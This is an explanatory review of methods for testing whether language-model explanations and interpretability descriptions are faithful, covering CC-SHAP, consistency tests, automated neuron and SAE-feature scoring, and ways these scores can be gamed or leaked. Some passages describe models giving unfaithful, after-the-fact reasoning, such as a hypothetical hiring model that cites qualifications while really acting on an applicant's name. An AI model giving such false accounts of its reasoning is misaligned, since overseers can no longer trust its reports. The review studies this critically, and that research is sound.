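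Parcalabescu and Frank regard self-consistency as necessary for correctness but not sufficient. If they are right, failing a perfect test would prove an explanation wrong. But correct explanations can also fail real tests, as the review with two decisive words shows. Inserted words can make the model focus on another part of the question, and an explanation that cites that part may be right even though it never mentions the insertion. Parcalabescu and Frank add that nobody should expect a model to mention a hint it did not recognise. Zaman and Srivastava (2026), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, agree that the absence of the hint from the reasoning doesn't by itself prove the reasoning unfaithful. A failure is the strongest evidence against an explanation when the altered input is natural and the explanation includes a definite claim, for example that the model could not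 classify the review without certain words.

*Breaking the Chain* (2026) shows that passing a consistency check may establish little about whether an explanation is right. In its experiments, a model produces a structured intermediate result before its decision, and a fixed rule computes which decision that result implies. For example, a model might mark an essay on several criteria and then give a grade, which the total of the marks is supposed to determine. If the grade fits the total, the model is consistent, but it may have chosen the grade from reading the essay and filled in the marks to match. *Breaking the Chain* therefore also changes the intermediate result and checks whether the decision changes accordingly.

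Even this check can pass a wrong explanation, and the problem is worse in a version adapted from Madsen and colleagues. In *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?* (2026), a model edits its own explanation to support a different answer, then reads the edited version in a new session. If it now gives the different answer, the original explanation counts as faithful. But a model that follows whatever reasoning it reads would pass every time, even when its first answer had nothing to do with the explanation.

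### Comparing what drives the answer and the explanation

Parcalabescu and Frank offer their own measure, CC-SHAP, which compares how much each word of the input contributes to the answer and to the explanation. They first estimate a Shapley value *φ* for each word's effect on the answer. They divide each value by the total size of all of them, so that word *j* gets a ratio:

*r(j)* = *φ(j)* / Σ |*φ(i)*|

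They do the same for every token of the explanation as the model generates it, and average the ratios. This gives one list for the answer and one for the explanation. CC-SHAP is the cosine similarity between the two lists. It ranges from −1 to 1, and a high score means that the model used the input in similar ways for the answer and the explanation.

In the review example, "brilliant" and "moving" contribute equally to the answer and "film" contributes nothing, so the list for the answer is (0.5, 0.5, 0). If the explanation depends on the same words to the same extent, the CC-SHAP score is 1. If it depends on "brilliant" alone, its list is (1, 0, 0) and the score is about 0.71. If it depends only on "film", the score is 0.

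CC-SHAP gives a graded result and doesn't require anyone to judge whether an explanation mentions a hint. But the objection still applies, and Parcalabescu and Frank don't claim otherwise. They call CC-SHAP a self-consistency measure that comes a step closer to the model's workings. The step is small, because SHAP gets its values by hiding parts of the input and measuring how the output probabilities change. The researcher doesn't have to design any edits, but the model still runs on incomplete text.

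The inputs that influence an explanation can also differ from the inputs it cites. Suppose a hiring model rejects an applicant because of her name, and the name also leads it to cite her qualifications as the reason. The name has the most influence on both the decision and the explanation, so CC-SHAP is high even though the explanation is false. A correct explanation can also score low, because to write a grammatical sentence about a film, the model uses words that didn't affect its answer.

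Later measures examine more of the model's internal workings. *Towards Faithful Natural Language Explanations* (2025) uses activation patching, which means copying activations from one run of the model into another to see how the output changes. *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding* (2026) compares the concepts active in a model when it answers directly with those active when it writes out its reasoning. Because a concept can be active in both runs without affecting the answer, the paper removes the shared concepts from the direct run and measures how far the answer's probability falls. A fall near zero suggests that the reasoning may be a rationalisation after the fact. A large fall shows that the shared concepts support the answer, but not that the written reasoning reports them accurately. The applicant's name, for example, could be one of those concepts even if the reasoning never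 mentions it.

### Eleven models, five tasks

Earlier studies had used different models and data, so nobody could tell whether their tests agreed. Parcalabescu and Frank ran those tests and CC-SHAP on 11 models and five tasks, with 100 examples per task. The models were GPT-2 and ten versions of Llama 2, Mistral and Falcon. The tasks included judging whether one sentence follows from another, spotting the statement that violates common sense, and working out what a pronoun refers to.

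When the smallest Llama 2 model judged whether one sentence follows from another, the share of its explanations that passed ranged from 1% with biasing features to 65% with counterfactual edits. On the same task, GPT-2 always passed with biasing features and paraphrasing, and never with early answering, filler tokens or added mistakes. GPT-2 kept its answer whatever these five tests did to the text, so it passed the two where an unchanged answer counts as a pass and failed the three where the answer has to change. Counterfactual edits did change some of its answers, and it passed that test only 58% of the time. With chain-of-thought, GPT-2 was right 37% of the time on a task where guessing gives 33%, so its unchanged answers in the other tests are little evidence of good reasoning.

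CC-SHAP agreed with the counterfactual edits test more often than with the other earlier tests. Its results also varied much less than those of the other tests across three repeated runs, which makes it more reliable but not more valid. The chat versions of Llama 2 and Mistral tended to look more self-consistent than the versions without chat training, and model size made no clear difference.

The disagreement supports a weaker conclusion than the one Parcalabescu and Frank draw from it. The tests can't all be measuring the same thing, so at most some of them measure correctness. One test might still measure it, or several might measure different parts of it. For example, counterfactual edits test an explanation written after the answer, while filler tokens test whether the answer depends on reasoning written before it, so a model could do well on one and badly on the other without either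 result being wrong.

### Predicting the model's next answers

An explanation that helps predict behaviour the model has not yet shown also gives some evidence that it is right. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026), a second model predicts how the first will answer a related question, with and without the first model's explanation. The explanations improved the predictions for every model in the study. A model's own explanations helped more than explanations from outside the model, which suggests that they contain some self-knowledge. Better predictions are stronger evidence than agreement on a single question, because an explanation that merely sounds good should not help much with new cases. They still don't show how the model reached its answers, and the study classed 5–15% of the explanations as egregiously misleading.

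Any such score becomes weaker evidence once a developer trains a model to raise it. *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) inserts something into a question and records whether the insertion changes the model's decision and whether the model's explanation mentions it. The training rewards explanations that mention the insertion if and only if it changed the decision. This may well make explanations more honest, but the training would produce a high score on the same test either way. Madsen and colleagues suggest a better check, which is to train on one kind of explanation and see whether other kinds improve.

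Some scores are easy to raise even without training. An explanation that repeats the whole question mentions every inserted word, so it can't fail the counterfactual edits test. *Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale*, which covers 75 models, examines how far such measures can be gamed. It proposes a simpler score, the correlation between how much an inserted word influences the model's answer and whether the explanation mentions that word. If explanations mention every inserted word, mention doesn't vary with influence, so repeating the question doesn't raise the score.

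### Testing the tests

To find out whether any of these measures tracks correctness, researchers need explanations they already know to be right or wrong. *A Comparative Study of Faithfulness Metrics for Model Interpretability Methods* (2022) defines a measure's diagnosticity as the probability that it ranks the more correct of two explanations higher. A measure that ranked explanations at random would have a diagnosticity of 0.5.

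*A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics* (2025) obtains pairs of correct and incorrect explanations by editing facts stored in a model. Suppose researchers edit a model so that it places the Eiffel Tower in Rome. When it answers a question that depends on the tower's location, an explanation that cites Rome should be correct for this model, and one that cites Paris should be wrong. The paper applied the idea to fact-checking, analogies, object counting and multi-step questions, using Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B.

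No measure did better than chance on every task with both models. Filler tokens scored 0.82 on fact-checking with Qwen but 0.28 with Gemma, where it usually ranked the wrong explanation higher. On the same task, CC-SHAP scored between 0.54 and 0.60. Paraphrasing beat chance most often in these first results, in five of eight combinations of task and model, but filler tokens ranks best overall in the published version of the paper. Counterfactual edits scored 0.00 throughout, probably because a pass-or-fail test usually gives both explanations the same result and so ranks neither higher. The scores of the chain-of-thought tests rose sharply when the paper used changes in probability instead of pass-or-fail results.

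The answer key has errors because editing the model doesn't always work. The paper measured which explanation in each pair was more predictable to the edited model. For fact-checking, it was nearly always the one labeled correct, but for analogies it was the one labeled correct less than half the time. CC-SHAP's most impressive score, 0.94 with Gemma, was on analogies, so it is hard to interpret.

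In *Faithfulness Metrics Don't Measure Faithfulness*, Gur-Arieh, Marasović and Geva (2026) leave the models unaltered and design tasks in which the output shows which intermediate steps must have produced it. They obtained 3,066 labelled chains of thought from ten models on 13 tasks. Most faithfulness measures performed near chance, and they got worse as the reasoning got longer. The best reached an AUROC of 0.70, meaning it would rank a randomly chosen faithful chain above a randomly chosen unfaithful one 70% of the time. For single steps of reasoning, the best AUROC was 0.59. Neither of the leading measures performed consistently across settings. The labels rely on the assumption that no other steps could have led to the output, but they don't depend on how convincing the reasoning sounds.

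*Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness* (Angdembay, Aryal and Rahimi, 2026) compared several measures with people's judgements of which chains of thought were unfaithful. Guessing "unfaithful" whenever the answer was wrong gave an AUROC of 0.696, at least as good as every purpose-built measure. A language model acting as judge did better, at 0.782. The annotators couldn't see what drove the model, so a wrong answer may have made them suspicious of the reasoning. Wrong answers may have affected the judge's ratings in the same way.

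Measures that use a model's internals need the same scrutiny. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) compared two models already ranked by an independent criterion. All of its measures distinguished the models, but one, which blocks the flow of information between parts of the text, ranked them in the wrong order. Without the independent criterion, a researcher could have reported this reversed ranking as a clear and statistically significant result.

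### Different explanations that pass the same tests

Mechanistic interpretability tries to work out the algorithm a network runs and which of its parts carry out each step. Output tests alone can't always settle this. For example, a network that answers yes when exactly one of two switches is on might check whether at least one switch is on and rule out the case where both are. Or it might check for the first switch on without the second, and then for the second on without the first. The two methods give the same answer in all four cases, so no test of outputs can distinguish them. But their intermediate steps differ, so a test that changes activations inside the network should be able to.

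In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux and colleagues (2025) checked whether such tests identify a single explanation. They used small networks that compute simple logical functions, so that they could list every candidate. Several circuits (parts of the network) each reproduced the network's behaviour, and a single circuit could have more than one interpretation. They also started from possible algorithms and searched the activations for places where changing a value had the effect the algorithm predicts. Several incompatible algorithms passed this test, and a single algorithm could match different places in the same network.

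These networks are tiny, so the result may not carry over directly to language models. But nobody can list every candidate explanation for a language model, so a researcher who finds one that passes won't know how many others would have passed. Méloux and colleagues suggest that this may not matter to someone who only wants to predict or control a network. Someone who wants to know which algorithm it runs would need stricter tests.

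## How does automated interpretability score an explanation?

A sparse autoencoder can have millions of features, and each one needs a description before anyone can use it to explain a model. That is too many for people to describe and check by hand. In *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) at OpenAI had GPT-4 write descriptions of the neurons in GPT-2, a much smaller language model, and then test those descriptions. Researchers call this approach automated interpretability.

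The test resembles forward simulation, but a language model makes the predictions instead of a person, and it predicts one neuron's activations rather than the whole model's output.

### Explain, predict, compare

The researchers run GPT-2 on a large collection of short texts and record how strongly the neuron activates on each token. They then show GPT-4 some of the texts, with the activations marked, and ask for a short description of what the neuron responds to. Atkinson and Feucht (2024), in *Automated Interpretability*, report that the researchers used the 20 texts with the highest activations because these led to better descriptions than random texts. The Decoder's *OpenAI tests whether GPT-4 can explain the workings of AI* quotes a typical description, "Fires when referring to movies, characters, and entertainment".

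Next, a fresh copy of GPT-4 acts as the simulator. It gets the description and some text, but not the neuron's activations, and predicts how strongly the neuron will activate on each token. The simulation score is the Pearson correlation between the predictions and the real activations:

*r* = Σ (*aᵢ* − *ā*)(*sᵢ* − *s̄*) / √[ Σ (*aᵢ* − *ā*)² × Σ (*sᵢ* − *s̄*)² ]

Here *aᵢ* is the real activation on token *i*, *sᵢ* is the predicted one, and *ā* and *s̄* are their averages. A score of 1 means the predictions rise and fall in exact proportion to the real activations, and 0 means the two have no linear relation.

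Suppose a neuron's activations on the five words of "Please don't stop singing now" are 0, 0, 8, 0 and 2. The description is "the word 'stop'", so the simulator predicts 0, 0, 10, 0 and 0. Both lists average 2. The products of the differences from the average add up to 4 + 4 + 48 + 4 + 0 = 60. The squared differences add up to 48 for the real activations and 80 for the predictions, so the correlation is *r* = 60 / √(48 × 80), or about 0.97.

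That score is close to perfect, but the description missed the neuron's response to "now". That response might be noise, or it might be a sign that the neuron has a second role in other texts. Missing it hardly affects the correlation because the activation on "stop" is much larger. The correlation also ignores scale, so a simulator that predicted 5 for "stop" instead of 10 would get the same score. We also can't tell from this sentence whether the neuron responds to "stop" only after "don't", because that more exact description would lead to the same five predictions.

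An explanation's score depends heavily on which texts the researchers choose. Most neurons are inactive on most text, so a small random sample may contain almost no activity to predict. Bills and colleagues also reported a "top-and-random" score, which mixes random texts with those that activate the neuron most. This score became standard because it is steadier when computed from a few texts, but it gives the strongest activations far more weight than they have in ordinary text.

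### Putting the predictions into the model

Correlation doesn't show whether an error, such as the missed activation on "now", would change GPT-2's next word. To find out, Bills and colleagues devised ablation scoring, in which they run GPT-2 with the simulator's predictions in place of the neuron's real activations. They then compare its probabilities for each next token with those of the unaltered model, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when the two sets of probabilities are identical.

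The size of the change means little by itself, since some neurons matter more than others. The researchers therefore also replace the neuron's activations with their average, which carries no information about the text:

ablation score = 1 − *D*(predictions) / *D*(average)

*D* is the divergence from the unaltered model, averaged over tokens and texts. If the average activation produces a divergence of 0.10 and the predictions produce 0.04, the score is 1 − 0.04/0.10 = 0.6. The score is 1 for perfect predictions, 0 for predictions that produce as much divergence as the average activation, and negative for worse ones.

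Atkinson and Feucht call ablation scoring the paper's gold standard, but it took too much compute to run on every neuron. Bills and colleagues compared it with the simulation score, found that correlation was a reasonable proxy, and mostly relied on correlation afterward. Many computational checks lack this kind of validation, but it only compares one computational score with another, and ablation scoring can itself be unreliable. If a neuron barely affects the output, both divergences are close to zero and their ratio is mostly noise.

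A description can also get a perfect ablation score without mentioning what the neuron does. OpenAI's summary of *Language models can explain neurons in language models* gives the example of a neuron that activates on full stops. The neuron might make the next word start with a capital letter, or it might add one to a count of sentences. "Activates on full stops" predicts the activations equally well in both cases, and ablation scoring requires only good predictions.

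### Detection and fuzzing

Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2025) argue in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* that simulation is the wrong test for explanations of SAE features. An SAE feature is zero on nearly all text, so most of the variation in its activations comes from whether it is active at all. They prefer to treat an explanation as a classifier that separates text that activates the feature from text that doesn't.

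A classifier can fail by being too broad or too narrow. EleutherAI, the research group behind this work, illustrated both in 2024 with a feature that activates on "stop" after "don't" or "won't". Suppose ten passages contain "stop", four of them after "don't", two after "won't" and four after something else. The description "the word 'stop'" fits all ten, including the six that activate the feature, so its recall is 100% but its precision is only 60%. The description "'stop' after 'don't'" fits four passages, all of which activate the feature, so its precision is 100%. But it misses the two with "won't", so its recall is 67%.

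In detection, a language model reads the description and a mixture of passages, then predicts which ones activate the feature. For each feature, Paulo and colleagues used 100 passages that activated it and 100 that didn't. They took the activating passages in equal numbers from ten bands of activation strength, so a description that fits only the strongest activations will score lower on the weaker ones. The scoring model doesn't have to identify the token responsible for the activation, so a description that names the right subject but the wrong word can still pass.

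Fuzzing tests whether a description identifies the tokens on which a feature is active, which detection does not test. The researchers take passages that activate the feature. In some they mark the tokens on which it is active, and in others they mark randomly chosen tokens on which it is inactive. The scoring model then judges from the description whether the marks are right. "The word 'stop'" should do well here even though it leaves out "don't" and "won't", because the feature does activate on "stop". Paulo and colleagues therefore recommend using both tests. A high fuzzing score with a lower detection score suggests that a description names the right tokens but not the contexts in which the feature activates on them.

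In both tests, the scoring model gives one yes or no per passage instead of a number per token, which makes them much cheaper than simulation. Paulo and colleagues estimate that scoring 100,000 features on 100 passages each with Llama 70B would cost about $590 with detection and $680 with fuzzing. Simulation would cost $3,600 if the model predicts every activation in one pass, and $18,700 if it goes token by token. The one-pass version also needs probabilities that the companies behind the strongest closed models don't provide.

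They tried two other ways of using a description as a classifier. Embedding scoring treats the description as a search query and checks whether a small model ranks activating passages above the rest, at about $50 for 100,000 features. Surprisal scoring measures whether a language model predicts activating passages better when given the description first. Surprisal scores agreed least with the others, and the team thinks the method's current form needs improvement.

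EleutherAI found a correlation of 0.61 between the simulation score and the average of the detection and fuzzing scores, which take less compute. Agreement with simulation is a weak test of these newer scores because simulation has its own problems, but a total mismatch would have been worrying. Fuzzing later proved to be the closest of the new scores to simulation, as expected, since both depend on finding the active tokens.

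### Does the feature respond to anything else?

A feature might respond to film titles and also to chemical formulas. "Film titles" is then an accurate description of part of its behaviour, and a misleading description of the whole. Puri, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *FADE*, measure this with a score called purity. A language model reads a sample of natural passages, some with high activations and some with low ones, and rates each 0, 1 or 2 for how clearly it expresses the described concept. The researchers drop the doubtful 1s, rank the remaining passages by how strongly they activate the feature, and compute the average precision:

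AP = Σ (*rⱼ* − *rⱼ₋₁*) × *pⱼ*

Here *pⱼ* and *rⱼ* are the precision and recall of the top *j* passages. For example, if three of five passages are about films and they rank first, second and fourth, precision is 1, 1 and 3/4 at the points where recall rises, and purity is the average of these values, about 0.92. If the film passages rank first, fourth and fifth, purity falls to 0.70, because two passages about something else activate the feature more strongly than two of the three film passages do.

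One feature in the study activated strongly on the word "each" but also on many unrelated words, so its purity was low. Puri and colleagues found many features with high simulation scores and low purity, so neither measure can replace the other.

Another of their scores, clarity, has a language model write new passages from the description alone and checks whether these activate the feature more than random passages do. One feature responds to the idiom "under someone's belt", but its description was just "belt". The natural passages that activated it contained belts, so purity was high. Passages written from the description could be about any belt, so clarity was low. Boggust, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Semantic Regexes*, point out that a slightly narrow description does not lower clarity, since every passage written from it may activate the feature. Detection penalizes a slightly broad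 description less than a slightly narrow one.

### What the feature does to the output

All these scores except ablation compare a description with the model's input text. Some features are easier to describe by their effect on the model's output. Paulo and colleagues found a feature in Google's Gemma 2 9B that makes the model write words related to reputation. The texts that activate it have no simple pattern, and its description scored only 0.6 on detection, where guessing would score 0.5.

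For such features they propose intervention scoring. The researchers have the model continue a set of prompts twice, once normally and once with the feature artificially strengthened. A second language model then reads the continuations. The score is how much more likely that model finds the description after reading the altered text than after the normal text:

*S* = average log *p*(description | altered text) − average log *p*(description | normal text)

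A strong enough intervention can make a model repeat the same word, an effect that is easy to describe but explains little. Paulo and colleagues therefore compared only interventions that change the model's output probabilities by the same amount. In their controls, features from a trained SAE scored differently from those of an SAE with random weights, and real descriptions scored differently from descriptions assigned at random. Features that scored badly on fuzzing tended to score slightly better on intervention, which fits the idea that some of them had seemed inexplicable only because researchers were describing what activates them instead of how they affect the output.

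Puri and colleagues use a similar test, which they call faithfulness, though the word usually has a broader meaning. They set the feature to several strengths and record the share of continuations that express the concept. If that share is 10% with the feature switched off and 55% at the most effective setting, the score is (0.55 − 0.10) / (1 − 0.10) = 0.5, or half of the possible increase. The formula uses only the best setting, so a feature can score well even if it works at one strength and fails at the others.

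Equal numbers on two of these scales can mean very different things. A description that carries no information would get roughly the following:

| Score | What it measures | Score with no information |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation | Does the description predict how strongly each token activates the feature? | 0 |
| Ablation | Can the predicted activations replace the real ones without changing the output? | 0 |
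| Detection | Does the description pick out the passages that activate the feature? | 0.5 |
| Fuzzing | Does it pick out the right tokens within them? | 0.5 |
| Purity | Are strong activations reserved for the described concept? | The share of rated passages that express the concept |
| Intervention | Does strengthening the feature change the output as described? | 0 |

### From GPT-2's neurons to millions of features

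The first results were poor. OpenAI published descriptions of all 307,200 neurons in GPT-2, and just over 1,000 of them scored 0.8 or more. OpenAI said most of those neurons were not very interesting. Scores were lower in later layers and for larger subject models, and people wrote better descriptions than GPT-4 did.

A score can be low because the description is wrong, because the simulator failed to apply a good description, or because the neuron responds to so many unrelated things that no short description fits it. Atkinson and Feucht report that simulators were worse than people at applying descriptions. To address the last problem, Bills and colleagues searched for combinations of neurons that would be easier to describe. They started from a random combination, had GPT-4 describe it, adjusted the combination to better match the simulator's predictions, and repeated these steps. In one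 layer, this raised the average top-and-random score from 0.147 for single neurons to 0.718. Because the search was designed to raise the score, the increase shows that describable combinations exist, but not that GPT-2 uses them.

SAEs are trained to find such combinations without using the score, which makes a high score more informative. Paulo and colleagues found SAE features scored significantly higher than neurons, even when they counted only the most active neurons on each token. Descriptions by Llama 3.1 70B also scored about as well as those written by a person, so the gap OpenAI reported in 2023 had closed, at least on these scores and for these features.

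The basic procedure has hardly changed since. Boggust and colleagues used it in 2025 to compare ordinary descriptions with ones in a restricted notation, in which, for example, a single symbol stands for any colour word. They had GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, write and score descriptions of 100 features per layer, and reported six scores instead of one. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (van der Ben, Roch and colleagues, 2026) describes such scores as the dominant way to judge whether SAE features are interpretable. Its pipeline shows Gemini Flash, a small Google model, ten passages of 32 tokens and scores the resulting descriptions by simulation, detection, fuzzing and purity. *NeuronScope* (2026) divides a neuron's activations into groups, describes each group separately, and scores each description by how well it predicts activations on held-out data. *Linear Explanations for Individual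 Neurons* (2024) adapted simulation to models that process images.

As evidence, these scores have an advantage over researchers reading a few examples and finding that a description fits. The scoring model is given the description but not the activations, and wrong predictions on text that wasn't used to write the description count against it, whether or not anyone finds the description convincing. An explanation that didn't depend on the model, like the output of an edge detector, would make the same predictions for every feature and be wrong about nearly all of them. The text-based scores also avoid the damaged inputs that make removal tests hard to interpret, because the model runs on ordinary passages.

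A good score supports a claim about when a feature activates on text like the sample. OpenAI warns that even a high-scoring description could do very badly on unfamiliar text, because it records a correlation and not the mechanism behind it. Van der Ben and colleagues repeated the scoring with different passages and found that the choice of passages also matters more than one would hope.

The other advantage is scale. In 2024, EleutherAI estimated that it could describe and score 1.5 million GPT-2 features for about $1,300 using Llama 3.1, compared with around $200,000 using earlier methods. Van der Ben and colleagues say that tests based on intervention can't yet cover so many features. They want researchers to use the cheaper scores for coverage and interventions to check how the features affect the model's behaviour.

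## Can a wrong or unread explanation score well?

Suppose a neuron activates only on "2000", and its description is "the years 2000 and 2001". *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) shows that this description would almost certainly get a perfect simulation score, even though half of it is wrong.

OpenAI computed these scores on ten short texts per neuron, five with the strongest activations and five chosen at random. The first five all contain "2000", so the simulator gets them right. The mistake lowers the score only if one of the random five contains "2001". If a share *q* of all texts contain it, the probability is 1 − (1 − *q*)⁵, or about 5*q* when *q* is small. For a year that appears in one text in a thousand, the mistake would go unnoticed about 199 times out of 200.

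### Descriptions that are too broad

Huang and colleagues looked for such mistakes by building test sentences from the descriptions. They took 300 random neurons whose descriptions had scored at least 0.8. For each description, GPT-3.5 listed 20 words or phrases that fit it and put each one in a sentence. If the description is right, the neuron should activate on all of them. The team also searched a large collection of text for words that activated the neuron, and had GPT-3.5 judge whether they fit the description.

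The descriptions all had simulation scores between 0.8 and 1, but on average a neuron activated on only 64% of the words that fit its description (precision), and only 50% of the words that activated it fit the description (recall). One neuron, described as responding to days of the week, activated on "Wednesday" but not on "Thursday", and it also activated in a sentence about Philadelphia and the Declaration of Independence. The descriptions contained some information about their neurons, because descriptions paired with random neurons did far worse. Higher simulation scores did not go with better precision and recall (the correlation was −0.1), though the narrow range of scores left little room for a strong correlation.

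This test is stricter than the one OpenAI's descriptions were meant to pass. Huang and colleagues count any activation above zero, while OpenAI took a score above 0.8 to mean that a description accounts for most of the neuron's strongest activations. Still, few readers would take "days of the week" to mean "some days of the week, and some other things".

Vague wording makes it harder to say what would count as a mistake. More than 30% of the descriptions contain the phrase "related to". A neuron described as responding to "pizza and related food items" might respond to all Italian food or only to pizza ingredients. "Sentence-ending punctuation, specifically periods" might or might not include question marks. Huang and colleagues excluded ambiguous cases from their test, but anyone who uses the descriptions still has to interpret them.

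*Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) tests the formulas used to score descriptions of neurons instead of the descriptions themselves. In its example, a neuron activates only on pets, and four descriptions of it are compared on six pictures: two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo.

| Description | Recall | Precision | Intersection over union |
|---|---|---|---|
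| Dog | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 |
| Cat | 0.33 | 1 | 0.33 |
| Pet | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Animal | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Recall gives "animal" the same perfect score as "pet", and precision gives "dog" and "cat" the same perfect score as "pet". Intersection over union gives only "pet" a perfect score, because it divides the number of pictures that both fit the description and activate the neuron by the number that do at least one. Oikarinen and colleagues point out that a very common check, showing people the pictures that activate a neuron most and asking whether the description fits, measures only recall. It therefore can't distinguish "pet" from "animal".

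They turned the example into two tests. The missing labels test randomly deletes half of a neuron's correct labels, to imitate a description that is too narrow. The extra labels test adds as many wrong labels as there were correct ones, to imitate a description that is too broad. A sound score should fall in both cases. They tried 18 scores on real neurons from image and language models, and on idealised neurons that match a concept perfectly. A score passed if it fell noticeably for more than 90% of neurons in every test.

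Only five passed: correlation, cosine similarity, intersection over union, F1 (which combines precision and recall) and the area under the precision-recall curve. Correlation passed only with randomly sampled inputs. On real neurons, extra labels lowered it 99.9% of the time with random inputs, but only 60% of the time with OpenAI's mixture of top and random texts. The texts with the strongest activations can't show that a description is too broad, as in the example of "2000 and 2001", and the few random texts in the mixture seldom do.

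Most of the failures were related to how rarely neurons activate. Suppose a neuron activates on 10 of 10,000 pictures, and its description fits those 10 and 10 others. The description is twice as broad as it should be, yet it classifies 99.9% of the pictures correctly, while its intersection over union is only 0.5. The choice of formula therefore matters a great deal for SAE features, which are rarely active.

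Oikarinen and colleagues also compared the formulas on neurons whose function they knew, such as the final neurons of an image classifier, which each stand for one class. Correlation was best at ranking correct descriptions above incorrect ones. It scored 0.88 out of a possible 1, while the version with top and random inputs scored 0.66. They think a good formula must pass their two tests, but that passing them isn't enough to make a formula good.

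A random sample of texts may never activate a rare feature, and then it can't be used to test any description of that feature. In *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, Zhang and Wang (2026) imagine a feature that responds to Socrates and to Los Angeles and is active on about 0.01% of tokens. There is roughly an 85% chance that it never activates in 50 random passages of 32 tokens each. A researcher therefore needs some passages that activate the feature, and others that fit the description whether or not they activate it. Huang and colleagues used both kinds of passage.

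Better passages and a better formula would catch many wrong descriptions. A high score can mislead in four other ways, and each needs its own control.

| Problem | What is wrong | Control |
|---|---|---|
| Unreliable score | Another sample of passages would give a different score | Repeat the scoring on new samples |
| Leaked answer | A pattern in the test items gives the answers away | Score shuffled descriptions, and rules that ignore the description |
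| Trivial feature | The description is right, but the feature reflects the text and not anything the model learned | Repeat the whole procedure on a model with random weights |
| Missing causal role | The description fits the activations, but they do not affect the output as it suggests | Change the activations and check the output |

### Drawing new passages

Van der Ben and colleagues measured how much a feature's score depends on choices unrelated to the feature. They used SAEs on two language models, Pythia-160M and Apertus-8B, and scored features by simulation, detection, fuzzing and purity. They varied the text collection, the random draw of activating passages, the model that wrote the description, and the wording of the description.

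They summarised the results with the intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC), which compares the differences between features with the changes in each feature's own score:

ICC = variance between features / (variance between features + variance within features)

If the variance between features is 0.03, and a feature's score varies by 0.01 from one draw to the next, the ICC is 0.03 / 0.04 = 0.75. By the convention that van der Ben and colleagues follow, that is good, and anything below 0.5 is poor. An estimate can fall slightly below zero when repeated scores have nothing in common. For Pythia-160M, they found:

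| What changed | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text collection | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.08 | 0.12 |
| Draw of passages | −0.02 | 0.18 | 0.35 | −0.01 |
| Model that wrote the description | 0.57 | 0.75 | 0.30 | 0.48 |
| Wording of the description | 0.86 | 0.82 | 0.24 | 0.65 |

A feature's simulation score on one draw of passages barely predicts its score on another. The draw accounted for 59% of the variance in Pythia's simulation scores, while the choice among three SAE architectures accounted for less than 7%. For simulation, detection and purity, the ten highest-scoring features on one draw overlapped with the ten highest-scoring on another about as much as two random selections would, or less. Choosing the highest-scoring features for closer study is therefore largely a matter of chance.

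Rewording a description changed its fuzzing scores by an unusually large amount, even though the rewording was meant to preserve the meaning. Researchers also cannot spot unstable scores by checking whether the descriptions change, because the descriptions stayed similar even when their scores changed.

Scores can differ between text collections because some features are specialised. A feature that responds to programming code, for example, may be easy to describe from code on GitHub but barely active on Wikipedia. Specialised features are unlikely to explain why the scores also disagreed between the Pile and C4, since both are collections of general web text.

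Van der Ben and colleagues stress that they tested reliability and not validity, so a score could do well on their test without measuring what it is meant to measure. The low ICCs mainly weaken claims about single features, because random errors tend to cancel out in an average over hundreds of features. But Pythia's mean simulation score ranged from 0.57 to 0.71 depending on the text collection, so two papers that use different text could report a difference between SAEs that comes entirely from the text. The experiments covered one layer of each model and one scoring model, Gemini Flash, and other set-ups may be more stable. Repeating the draw is the easiest way to check, and the paper recommends doing so before interpreting any scores.

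### Scoring without the description

The description "the word 'stop'" got a simulation score of about 0.97 for the neuron that responds to "stop" in "Please don't stop singing now". "Stop" is the middle word of the five. Because correlation ignores scale, a program that predicts 1 for the middle word and 0 for the others would get the same score without using the description. It would do about as well on any neuron if whoever prepared the texts had put the strongest activation in the middle.

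*Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (Chen, 2026) examined 500 random features from a GPT-2 SAE on Neuronpedia, a public website that stores SAE features and their scores. The stored passages are 17 tokens long, and in 91.3% of those that activate the feature, the strongest activation is on the ninth token, in the centre. Predicting 1 for the ninth token and 0 for the rest gives an average correlation of 0.73 with the actual activations.

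The marks in the website's fuzzing tests also make it possible to score well without reading the description. In passages that activate the feature, the marks nearly always include the centre token, and in the others they almost never do. Chen tried the rule "answer yes if the centre token is marked" and measured its balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on the two kinds of passage. The rule scored 0.979. The language models whose answers Neuronpedia had stored scored 0.838 on the same tests, even though they had read the descriptions. A rule that only counted the marks scored 0.969, because passages that did not activate the feature had more of them (3.6 on average, against 1.9).

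Chen found other leaks in Delphi, EleutherAI's scoring software. Delphi no longer centres its passages by default, but it always marks the same position in passages that don't activate the feature, so a rule that checks only this position scores 0.978. Delphi also uses the same random seed to choose the passages for writing a description and those for testing it, so the describing model had already seen 10 of the 50 test passages for every feature.

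For each neuron, OpenAI's 2023 data lists the five texts with the strongest activations first. Predicting activity throughout those five texts and nowhere else gives a correlation of 0.227 across 400 neurons, compared with 0.160 for GPT-4's simulations. GPT-4 never saw this order, so it couldn't have used it. But the comparison shows how much of a simulation score can come from distinguishing active texts from inactive ones, without identifying which tokens activate the neuron.

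The figure of 0.979 needs some caution because it comes from a single-author preprint and depends on reconstructed marks. Neuronpedia did not store which tokens were marked, so Chen reconstructed the marks from the website's code and had to infer which version the site had used. If the marks in the non-activating passages were at random positions, the centre rule would score 0.880. That is still above 0.838, but it would score higher on only 523 of 1,001 runs, which is not statistically significant. The result for counting marks is more secure because it doesn't depend on their positions.

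There is also no good evidence that the language models used the shortcut. If they had relied fully on the centre token, they would have scored higher than they did. In the few cases where the centre rule gives the wrong answer, 16 for each scoring model, the models were usually right. But their accuracy tended to be higher on features where counting marks worked well, so Chen leaves open whether they used the count.

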